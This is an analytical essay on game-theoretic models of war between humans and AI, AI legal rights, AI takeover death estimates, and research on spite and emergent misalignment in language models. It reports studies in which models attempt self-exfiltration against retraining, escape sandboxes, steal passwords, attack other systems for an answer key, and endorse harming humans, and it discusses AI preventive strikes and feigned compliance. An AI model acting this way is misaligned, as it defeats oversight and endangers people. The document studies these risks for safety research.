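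All this makes the outcome uncertain, but Goldstein points out that two sides can be uncertain and still agree. Both might put their chance of winning at 50 per cent and have no trouble settling. He gives several reasons why their estimates would differ. AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans, and each side has a motive to bluff. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile servant, and so take a human victory for granted. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, these people would expect to get the other four fifths by fighting, so they would offer the AI at most a fifth. An AI with more than a one-in-four chance of winning would then do better to fight.

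Human overconfidence is the most persuasive of these reasons, but it fits poorly with Goldstein's assumption that both sides are largely rational. People could also correct it in advance. Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research on how AIs work internally, and war games that include AIs.

### A power shift in two rounds

Goldstein's next cause of war is a power shift, in which one side expects to be weaker later. He describes it only in words, but a small numerical example shows how it works. Humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps both pots. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first round but only 0.3 in the second, when the AI will be stronger.

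If humans attack now, they can expect

0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28.

If they keep the peace, the most they can get in the first round is the whole pot. In the second round, the AI needs to offer them only what they could expect from fighting at that point, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.24 = 1.24,

and humans do better to attack.

The AI would much rather have peace, because it can expect only 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 from an early war but would get 0.76 from peace even if it gave up the whole first pot. If it promised to leave humans 0.3 in the second round and kept its promise, humans would get up to 1.3 in total and the AI would still get 0.7, so both would be better off than if they fought. But once the second round came, the AI could insist on 0.76, so humans have no reason to rely on the promise.

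Humans start the war in this example, but the AI might strike before them if attacking first gave it an advantage. Suppose that a first strike raised its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3. Its expected payoff from war would then rise from 0.32 to 0.48, so an AI that foresaw the human attack would strike first even though it wanted peace. DiGiovanni's phrase about an AI "especially willing to initiate conflicts" describes neither case well, because the AI either doesn't start the war or starts it only because humans were about to.

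States have fought to prevent such shifts in power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects large shifts with AI because developers can make AIs more capable by adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as they do so, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous, since two rational sides may be able to adjust their bargain peacefully if power shifts gradually. Human leaders might also blame AIs for unemployment and start a war as a diversion. Some scholars explain the Falklands War of 1982 as a diversion of this kind.

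Small changes to the numbers reverse the result of the two-round example. If war destroyed a quarter of each pot instead of a fifth, attacking would bring humans 1.2 and peace up to 1.225, so they would settle. They would also settle if a limit on the AI's growth kept humanity's later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.3, because peace would then be worth up to 1.32. Goldstein recommends such limits, but he doubts that the two sides could agree on how far an AI may improve itself, because any compromise that allows some improvement allows some shift in power. He sees the same difficulty with off-switches, since an AI that accepts one gives up power. In the example, however, a small shift in power does not lead to war. Checking that the AI stays within the limit is a harder problem than agreeing on one.

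Humans decide whether to attack based on how much they expect the AI to leave them later, regardless of how much it minds the suffering of war. If they knew that the AI wanted them to have more than 0.28 in the second round, they would have no reason to attack. Alignment would therefore help only if people could verify it, since they might well attack an aligned AI that they wrongly distrusted.

### Limits on how a war is fought

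The amount of suffering in a war depends heavily on whether the two sides hold back. In a limited war, they spare some targets or avoid some weapons, and may fight only for better terms in a later settlement. In a total war, each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. Goldstein models the choice as a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. His payoffs for humans and an AI are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

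| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability r. Its expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.2r from total war and 0.4r from limited war, so it does better by holding back only if r is above one half. Two sides that both want a limited war can still fight a total one because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

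People often coordinate using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. If several players can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point. During the Korean War, China and the United States kept the fighting to a third country.

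Many such limits last because they protect both sides. A government that bombs enemy cities can expect the enemy to bomb its own. Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AIs would lack this symmetry. If any AI might join the fighting, there are no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own. An AI without cities would lose nothing comparable if both sides started destroying cities. It could take human prisoners while humans held no AI prisoners whose treatment it cared about. It may be immune to biological weapons, and would then have no reason to fear that humans would retaliate with them. Because data centres may stand inside cities, even a human attack on the AI could kill large numbers of civilians.

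For this reason, the missing focal points matter more for suffering than the other two causes of war. The rules at risk protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight. AIs might also be victims, if they can suffer. Goldstein notes that people sometimes take pleasure in the pain of outsiders, and they are very likely to see AIs as outsiders.

The table may be too optimistic because it gives the AI a higher payoff in a limited war. An AI with nothing comparable to protect might have no such preference, and then no focal point would restrain it. But an AI that cared about suffering could keep the war limited almost by itself. If concern about the harm its own total war would do lowered its payoff from total war by more than 0.1, it would do better to hold back whatever it expected humans to do, and humans who knew this would do best to hold back too. An AI's indifference to suffering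 therefore matters a good deal here, although it made no difference to the human decision in the two-round example.

Goldstein suggests that humans could create the missing symmetry by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, and keeping civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones. Humans could also publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. The list would deter only an AI that could not quickly copy itself to other computers.

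### Compromise, and AIs too strong to need a war

Most parties with different values never go to war with each other. The law professor Peter Salib gave an example in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war would bring some losses and trade can continue for a long time. An AI whose power grew in small steps might find compromise useful at every step, and anyone who predicts war should explain why the AI would depart from this pattern.

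Goldstein agrees that most conflicts end without violence, as the bargaining model predicts. But he argues that peace among humans depends on conditions that may not hold with AIs, including familiar opponents, slow changes in power and shared customs of war. This is a good reply to an argument from general experience, because peace between states whose strength changes over decades is weak evidence about an opponent that might overtake humanity in a few years. It is a reason to be less confident of peace, but not an estimate of how likely war is.

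Other critics think that even expecting a war is too optimistic, because a vastly stronger AI could simply take what it wanted. Another reader of Goldstein's forum post compared such an AI to a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's models do not cover this case, because he restricts them to what he calls a wide middle range of AI capabilities, in which neither side can be sure of an easy victory.

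A third reader doubted that the middle range is wide. If AIs went from clearly weaker than humanity to clearly stronger within months, the two sides would have little time to bargain or fight. This is a problem for Goldstein's argument, because rapid self-improvement, one of his main reasons to expect preventive war, would also shorten the period in which such a war could happen. Before that period, humans could switch the AI off without a war, and afterward they could no longer resist it. Preventive war is most likely if AIs grow fast enough to alarm people but slowly enough to give them time to act.

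### Legal rights and small trades

In the two-round example, both sides would gain if the AI could make a binding promise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the rights to enter contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have, to make some binding deals possible.

They begin with present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer gains by shutting down or retraining an AI that serves it imperfectly, and the state would help if the AI resisted. A capable AI that foresees this has a reason to disable humans first. In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it, and shutdown and retraining count as human attacks. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so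 both attack. Threats of punishment would not change the AI's choice, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would fail too, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract against either party, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange brings each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. Peace then becomes stable, but only if each side expects it from the other, as in a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AIs the rights early. While AIs are still weak, humans could keep all the value of the AIs' work, so agreeing to share it would be a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

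The number 1,667 is only an illustration, but the argument depends on trade continuing for a long time. In the model, an attacker receives 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trading. If the attacker kept those earnings, it would gain by attacking an unsuspecting partner once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remained. Both sides would foresee this, so a known end to trade could lead them to fight at once. Salib conceded to Filan that a predictable date for a future war would give both sides a reason to start it now.

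How long trade can last depends on how long humans remain useful to AIs. Humans can be useful even if they aren't better than AIs at anything. Salib's example is a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying $300 to someone who needs a full hour, because her half hour is worth $1,000. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power for something it valued more. Filan replied that the AI might pay less than people need to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might take more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that either could happen.

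Filan also worried that trade would make AIs better at war. The two-round example shows how this could outweigh its benefits. Suppose that trade in the first round brings humans an extra 0.05. Peace is then worth up to 1.29 to humans, slightly more than the 1.28 they expect from attacking. But if the same trade strengthens the AI enough to cut humanity's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.21 and humans attack.

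To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep their activities private. They would also penalise AIs severely for increasing their power without permission. These rules work only while humans are strong enough to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and people had nothing to offer it. Trade would also do little to prevent war with an AI that values human suffering for its own sake. Salib compared that case to a dispute over something that the two sides cannot share.

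*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate. Some experts object that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that they would not, because courts already balance one party's rights against another's and the law provides fair procedures for restricting rights. That may be legally correct, but a lawful off-switch does little to reassure an AI, because whoever holds the switch can still break a promise to the AI.

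In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that attempts to control AIs by threat themselves cause conflict. Ordering an AI to adopt its makers' values or face destruction can work only if the AI values its own survival and its makers always remain more powerful. Sekatskaya thinks they cannot, and that AIs will pretend to comply until they are able to defect. As evidence, the paper cites an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself out of its developer's control in 35 to 80 per cent of cases when given information about a new training objective, compared with 0.5 per cent without that information. The researchers had given it the opportunity to escape, and trying to escape is different from attacking. Still, Salib and Goldstein's model assumes roughly this reaction to retraining.

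Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and AIs instead of control. But if such a contract covered the whole relationship, nobody could enforce it against a side that had already won. Salib and Goldstein find the same problem with a general peace treaty.

### Whether a takeover would be violent

AIs might also take power with little fighting. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and the probability of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. It includes the caveat that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative.

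Fighting would cause only some of these deaths. The largest part of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from the possibility that AIs' industry could make Earth uninhabitable after they had won. Keeping people alive through that expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough to make the AIs do it. An impatient AI might still refuse to delay its expansion to protect people, though impatience would also make a slow takeover less attractive and a deal with humans more attractive.

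Redwood Research estimates that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of all people on average, assuming that industrial expansion did not kill everyone. The toll could be almost zero or most of humanity. Weaker AIs are more likely to kill on a large scale because they would be less sure of winning by gentler means. The AIs in Goldstein's middle range, which have the most reason to bargain, could therefore also be among the deadliest if bargaining failed.

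Other guesses differ. One reader of the notes put the chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to keep humans alive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely. In the forum debate *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50 than to 99 per cent. These are personal judgements about deaths rather than suffering, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

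### The same war without an unaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein point out that aligned AIs could come into conflict if each faithfully served one of two hostile groups of people. The two-round example also works with a rival country in place of the AI, if that country's obedient AI will soon make it much stronger. The other country still expects 1.28 from war now and at most 1.24 from peace, so it attacks. The two countries might also disagree about who would win, because each would find it hard to judge what the other's AI could do in battle.

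Goldstein's arguments about information and shifting power are mainly reasons to fear AIs that people understand poorly and that grow stronger quickly. His conclusion requires conflicting goals, but human rivals already have those. It depends much more on how large the shift in power is relative to the destruction war would cause, and on whether the rising side can make binding commitments.

Misalignment more clearly affects how the war is fought. Two countries with obedient AIs would each still have civilians, cities and captured soldiers to protect, so both would have a reason to limit how they fought. Humans at war with an unaligned AI might be protected only if it cared what happened to them.

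## Whether training could make an AI want conflict

The AIs in the models so far treat war as a loss and risk it only for what they might win. Some preferences, such as spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk, reduce or remove that loss. Clifton calls them conflict-prone preferences because they shrink the range of settlements an agent prefers to fighting.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 Center on Long-Term Risk post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It might be spiteful toward everyone, or only toward those who have wronged it or who belong to some group. An AI that punishes a rival only to deter future attacks would not count as spiteful.

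### Spite in the bargaining model

Take again the dispute in which A and B have equal chances of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so that war brings each of them 0.4 on average. Suppose A values its own share minus s times B's share. A settlement that gives A the share x is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, while war is worth 0.4 − 0.4s. A prefers the settlement if

x > (0.4 + 0.6s)/(1 + s).

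This limit rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as s goes from 0 to 1. At s = 1, A dislikes B's gains as much as it likes its own.

| s | A's lowest acceptable share | Bargaining range if only A is spiteful | Bargaining range if both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 only |

If B's level of spite is t, the width of the range is

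0.2(1 − st)/((1 + s)(1 + t)).

If only one side is spiteful (t = 0), its spite can narrow the range but can't close it, however large s is. The range closes when s times t reaches 1. Two sides that know everything about each other and can keep their promises would therefore have no deal to make only if their combined spite were very high.

Spite does harm much sooner if the sides lack information. In the earlier example of a single demand, the indifferent AI asked for 0.65 and ended up at war 37.5 per cent of the time. If the AI is also spiteful, the same calculation puts the probability of war at

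(1 + s − c/C)/(2 + s),

where c is the AI's own cost of war and C the highest cost the rival might attach to it. With c = 0.1 and C = 0.4, an AI with s = 0.5 demands 0.70 and fights half the time. With s = 1 it demands 0.73 and fights 58 per cent of the time. It asks for more because a refusal now has a consolation, the damage that the war does to the rival.

A taste for risk can rule out every settlement that both sides prefer to war, even if neither bears the other ill will. Suppose A values a share x at x², so that it prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. War gives A an even chance of getting 0.8, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so A will not settle for a share below √0.32, or about 0.57. If B has the same taste for risk, it also needs about 0.57, so no division satisfies both.

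An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton considers the extreme cases, in which war leaves an agent no worse off by its own standards, quite unlikely. Milder versions are easier to imagine, and how likely they are depends on what training rewards.

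### How competition could reward spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could produce a spiteful AI. Harming rivals might raise the AI's score directly. A reputation for spite might make rivals back down. The AI might learn spite from people, or it might learn a sensible rule that leads to spiteful behavior in new situations.

Over many rounds, training that selects agents by rank directly favours those that harm their rivals. Suppose two agents each score 10, and one can take an action that lowers its own score to 9 and its rival's to 7. This action is a mistake if training rewards the absolute score, but it turns a tie into a win if training keeps whichever agent comes first. Wanting rivals to do badly is a simple motive that produces this behaviour. An agent that learned to value its score minus its rival's would have s = 1, the level at which two such agents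 have only one settlement left.

Selection by rank rewards this kind of harm most in contests between two agents. If a third agent also has 10 points and stays out of the conflict, the scores become 9, 7 and 10, and the third agent wins.

Evolutionary game theorists have studied the effect of reputation with models in which agents rationally pursue whatever they want, while selection acts on their material payoffs. Suppose two agents draw on a shared resource, and each unit is worth 12 minus the total number of units drawn. If both care only about their own payoff, each draws 4 units and gets 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. Now suppose one of them instead wants to maximise its lead over the other. Its best choice is to draw 6 units whatever the other does. An opponent that knows this does best by drawing 3, so the opponent gets 9 and the spiteful agent gets 18, which is more than it got when it cared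 only about its own payoff.

This works because the more one side draws, the less an extra unit is worth to the other. Economists call this property strategic substitution, and the game of Chicken has it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Possajennikov (2000) and Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) for the finding that such environments can select for spite. But selection favours spite only up to a point. Two agents that both maximise their lead draw 6 units each and get nothing. In this example, selection stops when both agents have s = 1/3. Each then draws 4.5 units and gets 13.5, which is less than the 16 that two selfish agents get, but neither would do better by becoming more or less spiteful.

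Spite also raises an agent's own payoff only if the opponent knows about it. If the opponent mistakes the spiteful agent for a selfish one and draws 4 units, the spiteful agent gets only 6 × (12 − 10) = 12, less than the 16 it would have had without spite. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), whom the post also cites, found that selection does not favour preferences about other agents when nobody can observe those preferences. But the opponent here gets only 8, so selection by rank would favour spite even when neither agent knows what the other wants, although selection by absolute payoff would work against it.

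### How much training is competitive

Both mechanisms require agents that can affect each other's results during training. Developers train AIs for board games and video games this way, but a language model learns mainly by predicting human text and then by completing tasks for a score. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it usually has no opponent.

Some of that scoring is still relative. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, a model makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. One attempt cannot sabotage another, so the algorithm cannot reward an attempt for harming the others, even though the method resembles selection by rank. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used an improved version of the method to train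 models on programming problems.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the training of leading commercial models involves competition between agents. When Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to repeat an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, they had to build their own training environments because they did not know the details of Anthropic's. Developers now often run many agents as a team, but this does not mean they train the agents against each other, and agents that share a task have little reason to harm each other.

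Today's language models are not trained against rivals, which is a good reason to doubt that competition has made them spiteful. This reason would be weaker if developers started training agents by having them negotiate, trade or attack each other's computer systems, and reinforcing the winner's behaviour.

### Spite learned from people

An AI could learn to want conflict by imitating people, even if it never competes with a rival during training. If the people it learns from often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, the AI might acquire a desire for revenge, since that is a simple motive that would produce the same behaviour. This requires that the training data contain such behaviour and that the training reward copying it, and both are true of language models. An AI might also learn to misjudge conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that human negotiators frequently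 overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that learned from them might make the same mistake and fight in cases where the people themselves would, on reflection, have settled.

A useful rule can also turn into spite when an agent applies it too widely. Human revenge probably began as a deterrent, but people in economic experiments take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. Training could produce something similar. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its severity. The agents look peaceful, but a misunderstanding could trigger the punishment, perhaps years later.

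Neither route requires developers to do anything unusual, so both are more relevant to current systems than the evolutionary models are. Researchers can also study the two routes by experiment.

### Models that turned malicious after narrow training

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further, on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o advocated eradicating humanity, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and told users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to the summaries on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of all cases. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples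 requested the flawed code for a computer security class. The malicious behavior therefore spread to other topics because of something the examples implied about the writer's intentions, not because of the flawed code itself.

Later experiments produced the effect with much milder material. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after being fine-tuned to express a liking for unpopular music, architecture and the like. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

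One explanation is that a language model learns many characters, or personas, from human writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes them as bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the training text, so strengthening one trait can bring out the rest. Human antisocial traits do occur together. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people and identified inappropriate emotional reactions, such as joy at another person's pain, as a central link between the three. They then fine-tuned language models on items from personality questionnaires, and as few as 36 items shifted the models' answers on other tests toward the human antisocial pattern. This is some evidence against expecting an unaligned AI to be merely indifferent, since enjoying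 other people's pain is close to spite.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. The kind nearest to spite was anti-human sentiment. They scored each change from 0 (fine-tuning made no difference) to 1 (the model now behaved badly every time). Averaged over the datasets, the score for anti-human sentiment was 0.46 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four other models scored about 0.25, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.8-27B scored zero. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect.

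The two newest models were the least affected, but this is weak evidence that the problem is going away. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, because it also became worse at ordinary tasks.

Another follow-up, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training could quickly undo the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions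 would be afterwards. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out existing tendencies.

### Harm as a means

Fine-tuning on a chosen dataset is artificial, since a developer has no reason to teach its model to write insecure code. But models often learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 environments they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked another organisation's computers to get an answer key. It did so even after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

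The model nevertheless behaved well in tests where it had no grader to satisfy. Its written reasoning during the attacks was about getting a high score, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself. In the bargaining model, it resembles an AI with s = 0 and no concern for others' losses. Such an AI would start a fight if it expected enough reward, but would otherwise have no interest in fighting.

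Golechha and colleagues found that all the openly available models they trained learned to cheat in at least one set-up, but broader misalignment followed only sometimes. One version of Olmo 7B, a small model, gave misaligned responses 65 per cent of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 2.5 per cent of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Framing a colleague can serve a purpose beyond harming them, so even the 65 per cent rate is poor evidence of spite.

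### Direct tests of spite and revenge

A better test would let a model harm someone by giving up something of its own, with nothing to gain. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came close with a game psychologists use to study punishment. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game is anonymous and nobody plays again, so the observer can't benefit from deterrence.

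One study compared 4,068 simulated observers, run on four language models, with 1,017 people. The models punished more often than people did, with odds about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished less as the price of punishing rose and more as the division became more unfair. The models mostly left equal divisions alone and punished any unequal one, even 16 points to 14, with less regard to the price.

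The models' behaviour looks like retribution rather than general ill will. An observer that valued its own points minus s times the divider's would give up 9 points to destroy 16 only if s were above 9/16, or about 0.56. An observer with that much spite toward everyone would also give up as many as 8 points to destroy a fair divider's 15, and the models did not generally do so. Retribution still counts as spite under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition if the models wanted the punishment for its own sake.

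There are reasons not to read too much into the models' choices. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing used up more of its points, which suggests that it gave the points little weight. Asking the models to report their emotions before deciding made them punish more, so the result depends partly on the wording of the task. The models are also old, and the two reasoning models were more sensitive than the other two to how many points punishing used up.

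Other games give only indirect evidence about vengefulness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had agents run on Qwen 2.5 models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pot and can punish one another at a cost. Human players' contributions fell over the rounds, but the agents' stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. Teo concludes that the agents did not revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. Such agents seem unlikely to hold grudges, but the finding is about their contributions, not how they punished.

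*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) offers a small test of unforgivingness in a market game with the same structure as the shared resource above. When the researchers made the opponent break a cooperative pattern and raise its output to 5.625, the agent responded by producing 5. Its most profitable response was about 4.7 by the game's profit formula, so retaliating cost it less than half a per cent of its profit. In the next round the opponent cut its output to 2.5, and the agent returned to a cooperative 3.75, whereas an unforgiving agent would have kept punishing.

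*The Pain Axis* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on harm without any purpose. In its experiment, a language model could either delete another model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or do nothing. It never chose deletion. The researchers then altered its internal activity while it ran, a technique called steering. The model deleted the other model 21 per cent of the time when steered in a random direction, and 58 per cent when steered toward a pattern associated with pain. But under the same pain steering it deleted its own weights 75 per cent of the time, which looks more like general destructiveness than hostility toward others. The absence of deletions without steering is reassuring about that model's normal behaviour, but the result from random steering is a warning that fairly crude interference can change it.

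### Whether a spiteful tendency would last

A model that praises the enslavement of humanity does not necessarily want it. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for studying traits that could lead to large-scale suffering, Taylor sets a sensible standard: a system prefers a result if it chooses actions that it believes make the result more likely, across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. None of the experiments above shows spite by this standard. The models with emergent misalignment are inconsistent and sometimes behave well, as if the malicious persona came and went. Such an AI would be bad at planning a long war, but a single malicious episode during a tense negotiation could be enough to start a war.

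*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports tests in which 20 language models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These preferences were mild, such as an aversion to tedious work, but the trend suggests that if a capable AI developed a desire for revenge, it might act on it more consistently than today's models would.

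Later training could also change or remove a spiteful tendency. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two accounts of how an AI's goals form. In the first, the order of training matters. Early habits that earned a high score develop into a lasting goal, which the AI then protects by behaving as its trainers want. Predicting whether such an AI would be spiteful requires predicting both which habits training produces and what goal they combine into, and some alignment researchers think predicting the goal is hopeless. In the second account, the order does not matter, and the goal depends only on the scoring rule and on what kinds of solution the system learns most easily. A competitive scoring rule could then lead to spite if the AI adopted the competition as its own goal, but not if it only pretended to while pursuing something else.

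Uncertainty about how early habits turn into goals equally weakens predictions of spite and hopes of preventing it. Harsh competition early in training therefore does not prove that the finished AI will want to harm its rivals.

### Proposals to train spite out

Several proposed remedies follow from these mechanisms. Developers could select agents by absolute performance instead of rank, so that an agent would no longer be rewarded for turning a 10–10 tie into a 9–7 win. They could give agents some reward for benefiting others, or replace zero-sum contests with tasks that teach the same skills. Where a model learns from people, they could filter out examples of pointless revenge. They could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. This would help with punishments so severe that they never come up in normal training.

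Another technique, inoculation prompting, came out of research on emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning, developers begin each example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The model can then produce the trait by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on its general character to change. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capital letters. The technique also reduces emergent misalignment, but prompts that resemble the instruction can still bring the trait back, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. A newer version adds safe examples under varied, neutral prompts to prevent this.

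Researchers developed these methods on language models that answer questions, and nobody knows whether the methods would remove a preference that matters in bargaining. Taylor describes more relevant experiments by Maxime Riché, who fine-tunes models to act spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, or on behalf of a spiteful user, and then checks whether the spite carries over to other settings. The agenda describes the design but gives no results.

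Any such method must separate spite from deterrence, since an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit. Removing real spite can also leave the AI with a smaller share when it bargains. In the bargaining model, a rival that makes the offer needs to give a selfish AI only 0.4, but must give 0.5 to one with s = 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this loss to be small in practice, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already settled on their demands. It judges efforts to reduce spite moderately more likely to do good than harm. If the AI is unaligned, the loss falls on the AI rather than on the people it was supposed to serve.

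## When a conflict would cause suffering and not only death

An AI that fights for resources and wins may simply kill whoever is in the way, and a quick death limits suffering. If all eight billion people alive suffered for a week and then died, their suffering would total about 150 million years. If a billion digital minds each suffered just as intensely for a thousand years, the total would be a trillion years, more than six thousand times as much. A war could cause suffering on that scale only if its victims stayed alive for a long time or new ones kept being created.

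There are four main ways this could happen.

| Route | Who suffers | What must be true | Must the AI want the suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to bystanders | People, animals or digital minds that neither side counts | The war lasts long or reaches very many of them | No |
| Suffering as a by-product of useful work | Forced workers, captives, simulated minds | Preventing the suffering takes effort or spoils the result | No |
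| Threats carried out | Whoever the opponent cares about | The opponent minds suffering but refuses the demand | Only as a tactic |
| Punishment for its own sake | The losing side | The winner keeps its victims alive | Yes |

### Bystanders, workers and simulated minds

Two AIs that didn't care about bystanders would not avoid a war just because it would ruin a billion bystanders' lives. But peace might not protect the bystanders either, since each AI could use its share of the resources in ways that hurt them. If suffering were proportional to the resources available to the AIs, a war that destroyed a fifth of those resources would reduce suffering by a fifth. Harm to bystanders therefore supports the claim about conflict only if fighting hurts them more than the peaceful use of the same resources would.

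A conflict might cause suffering as well as death, because a side in a hurry to win may not take the trouble to prevent it. DiGiovanni compares the possible treatment of digital minds to slavery. Slaveholders caused enormous suffering mostly without aiming at it, because they gave their victims little moral consideration. Future agents might likewise force digital minds to do the computing that a large civilisation needs. The danger is small if it is easy to design minds that work well without suffering. If it takes extra effort, an AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to make that effort, and competition with a rival gives it a reason not to.

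Simulations raise a similar problem. DiGiovanni expects advanced civilisations to want detailed simulations of others, partly to avoid harmful encounters with them. A simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain beings that suffer, and removing their suffering could make it less accurate. As in Clifton's example, such simulations may be the only way to learn how willing a rival is to fight, so two AIs might cause suffering on a vast scale even while avoiding a war.

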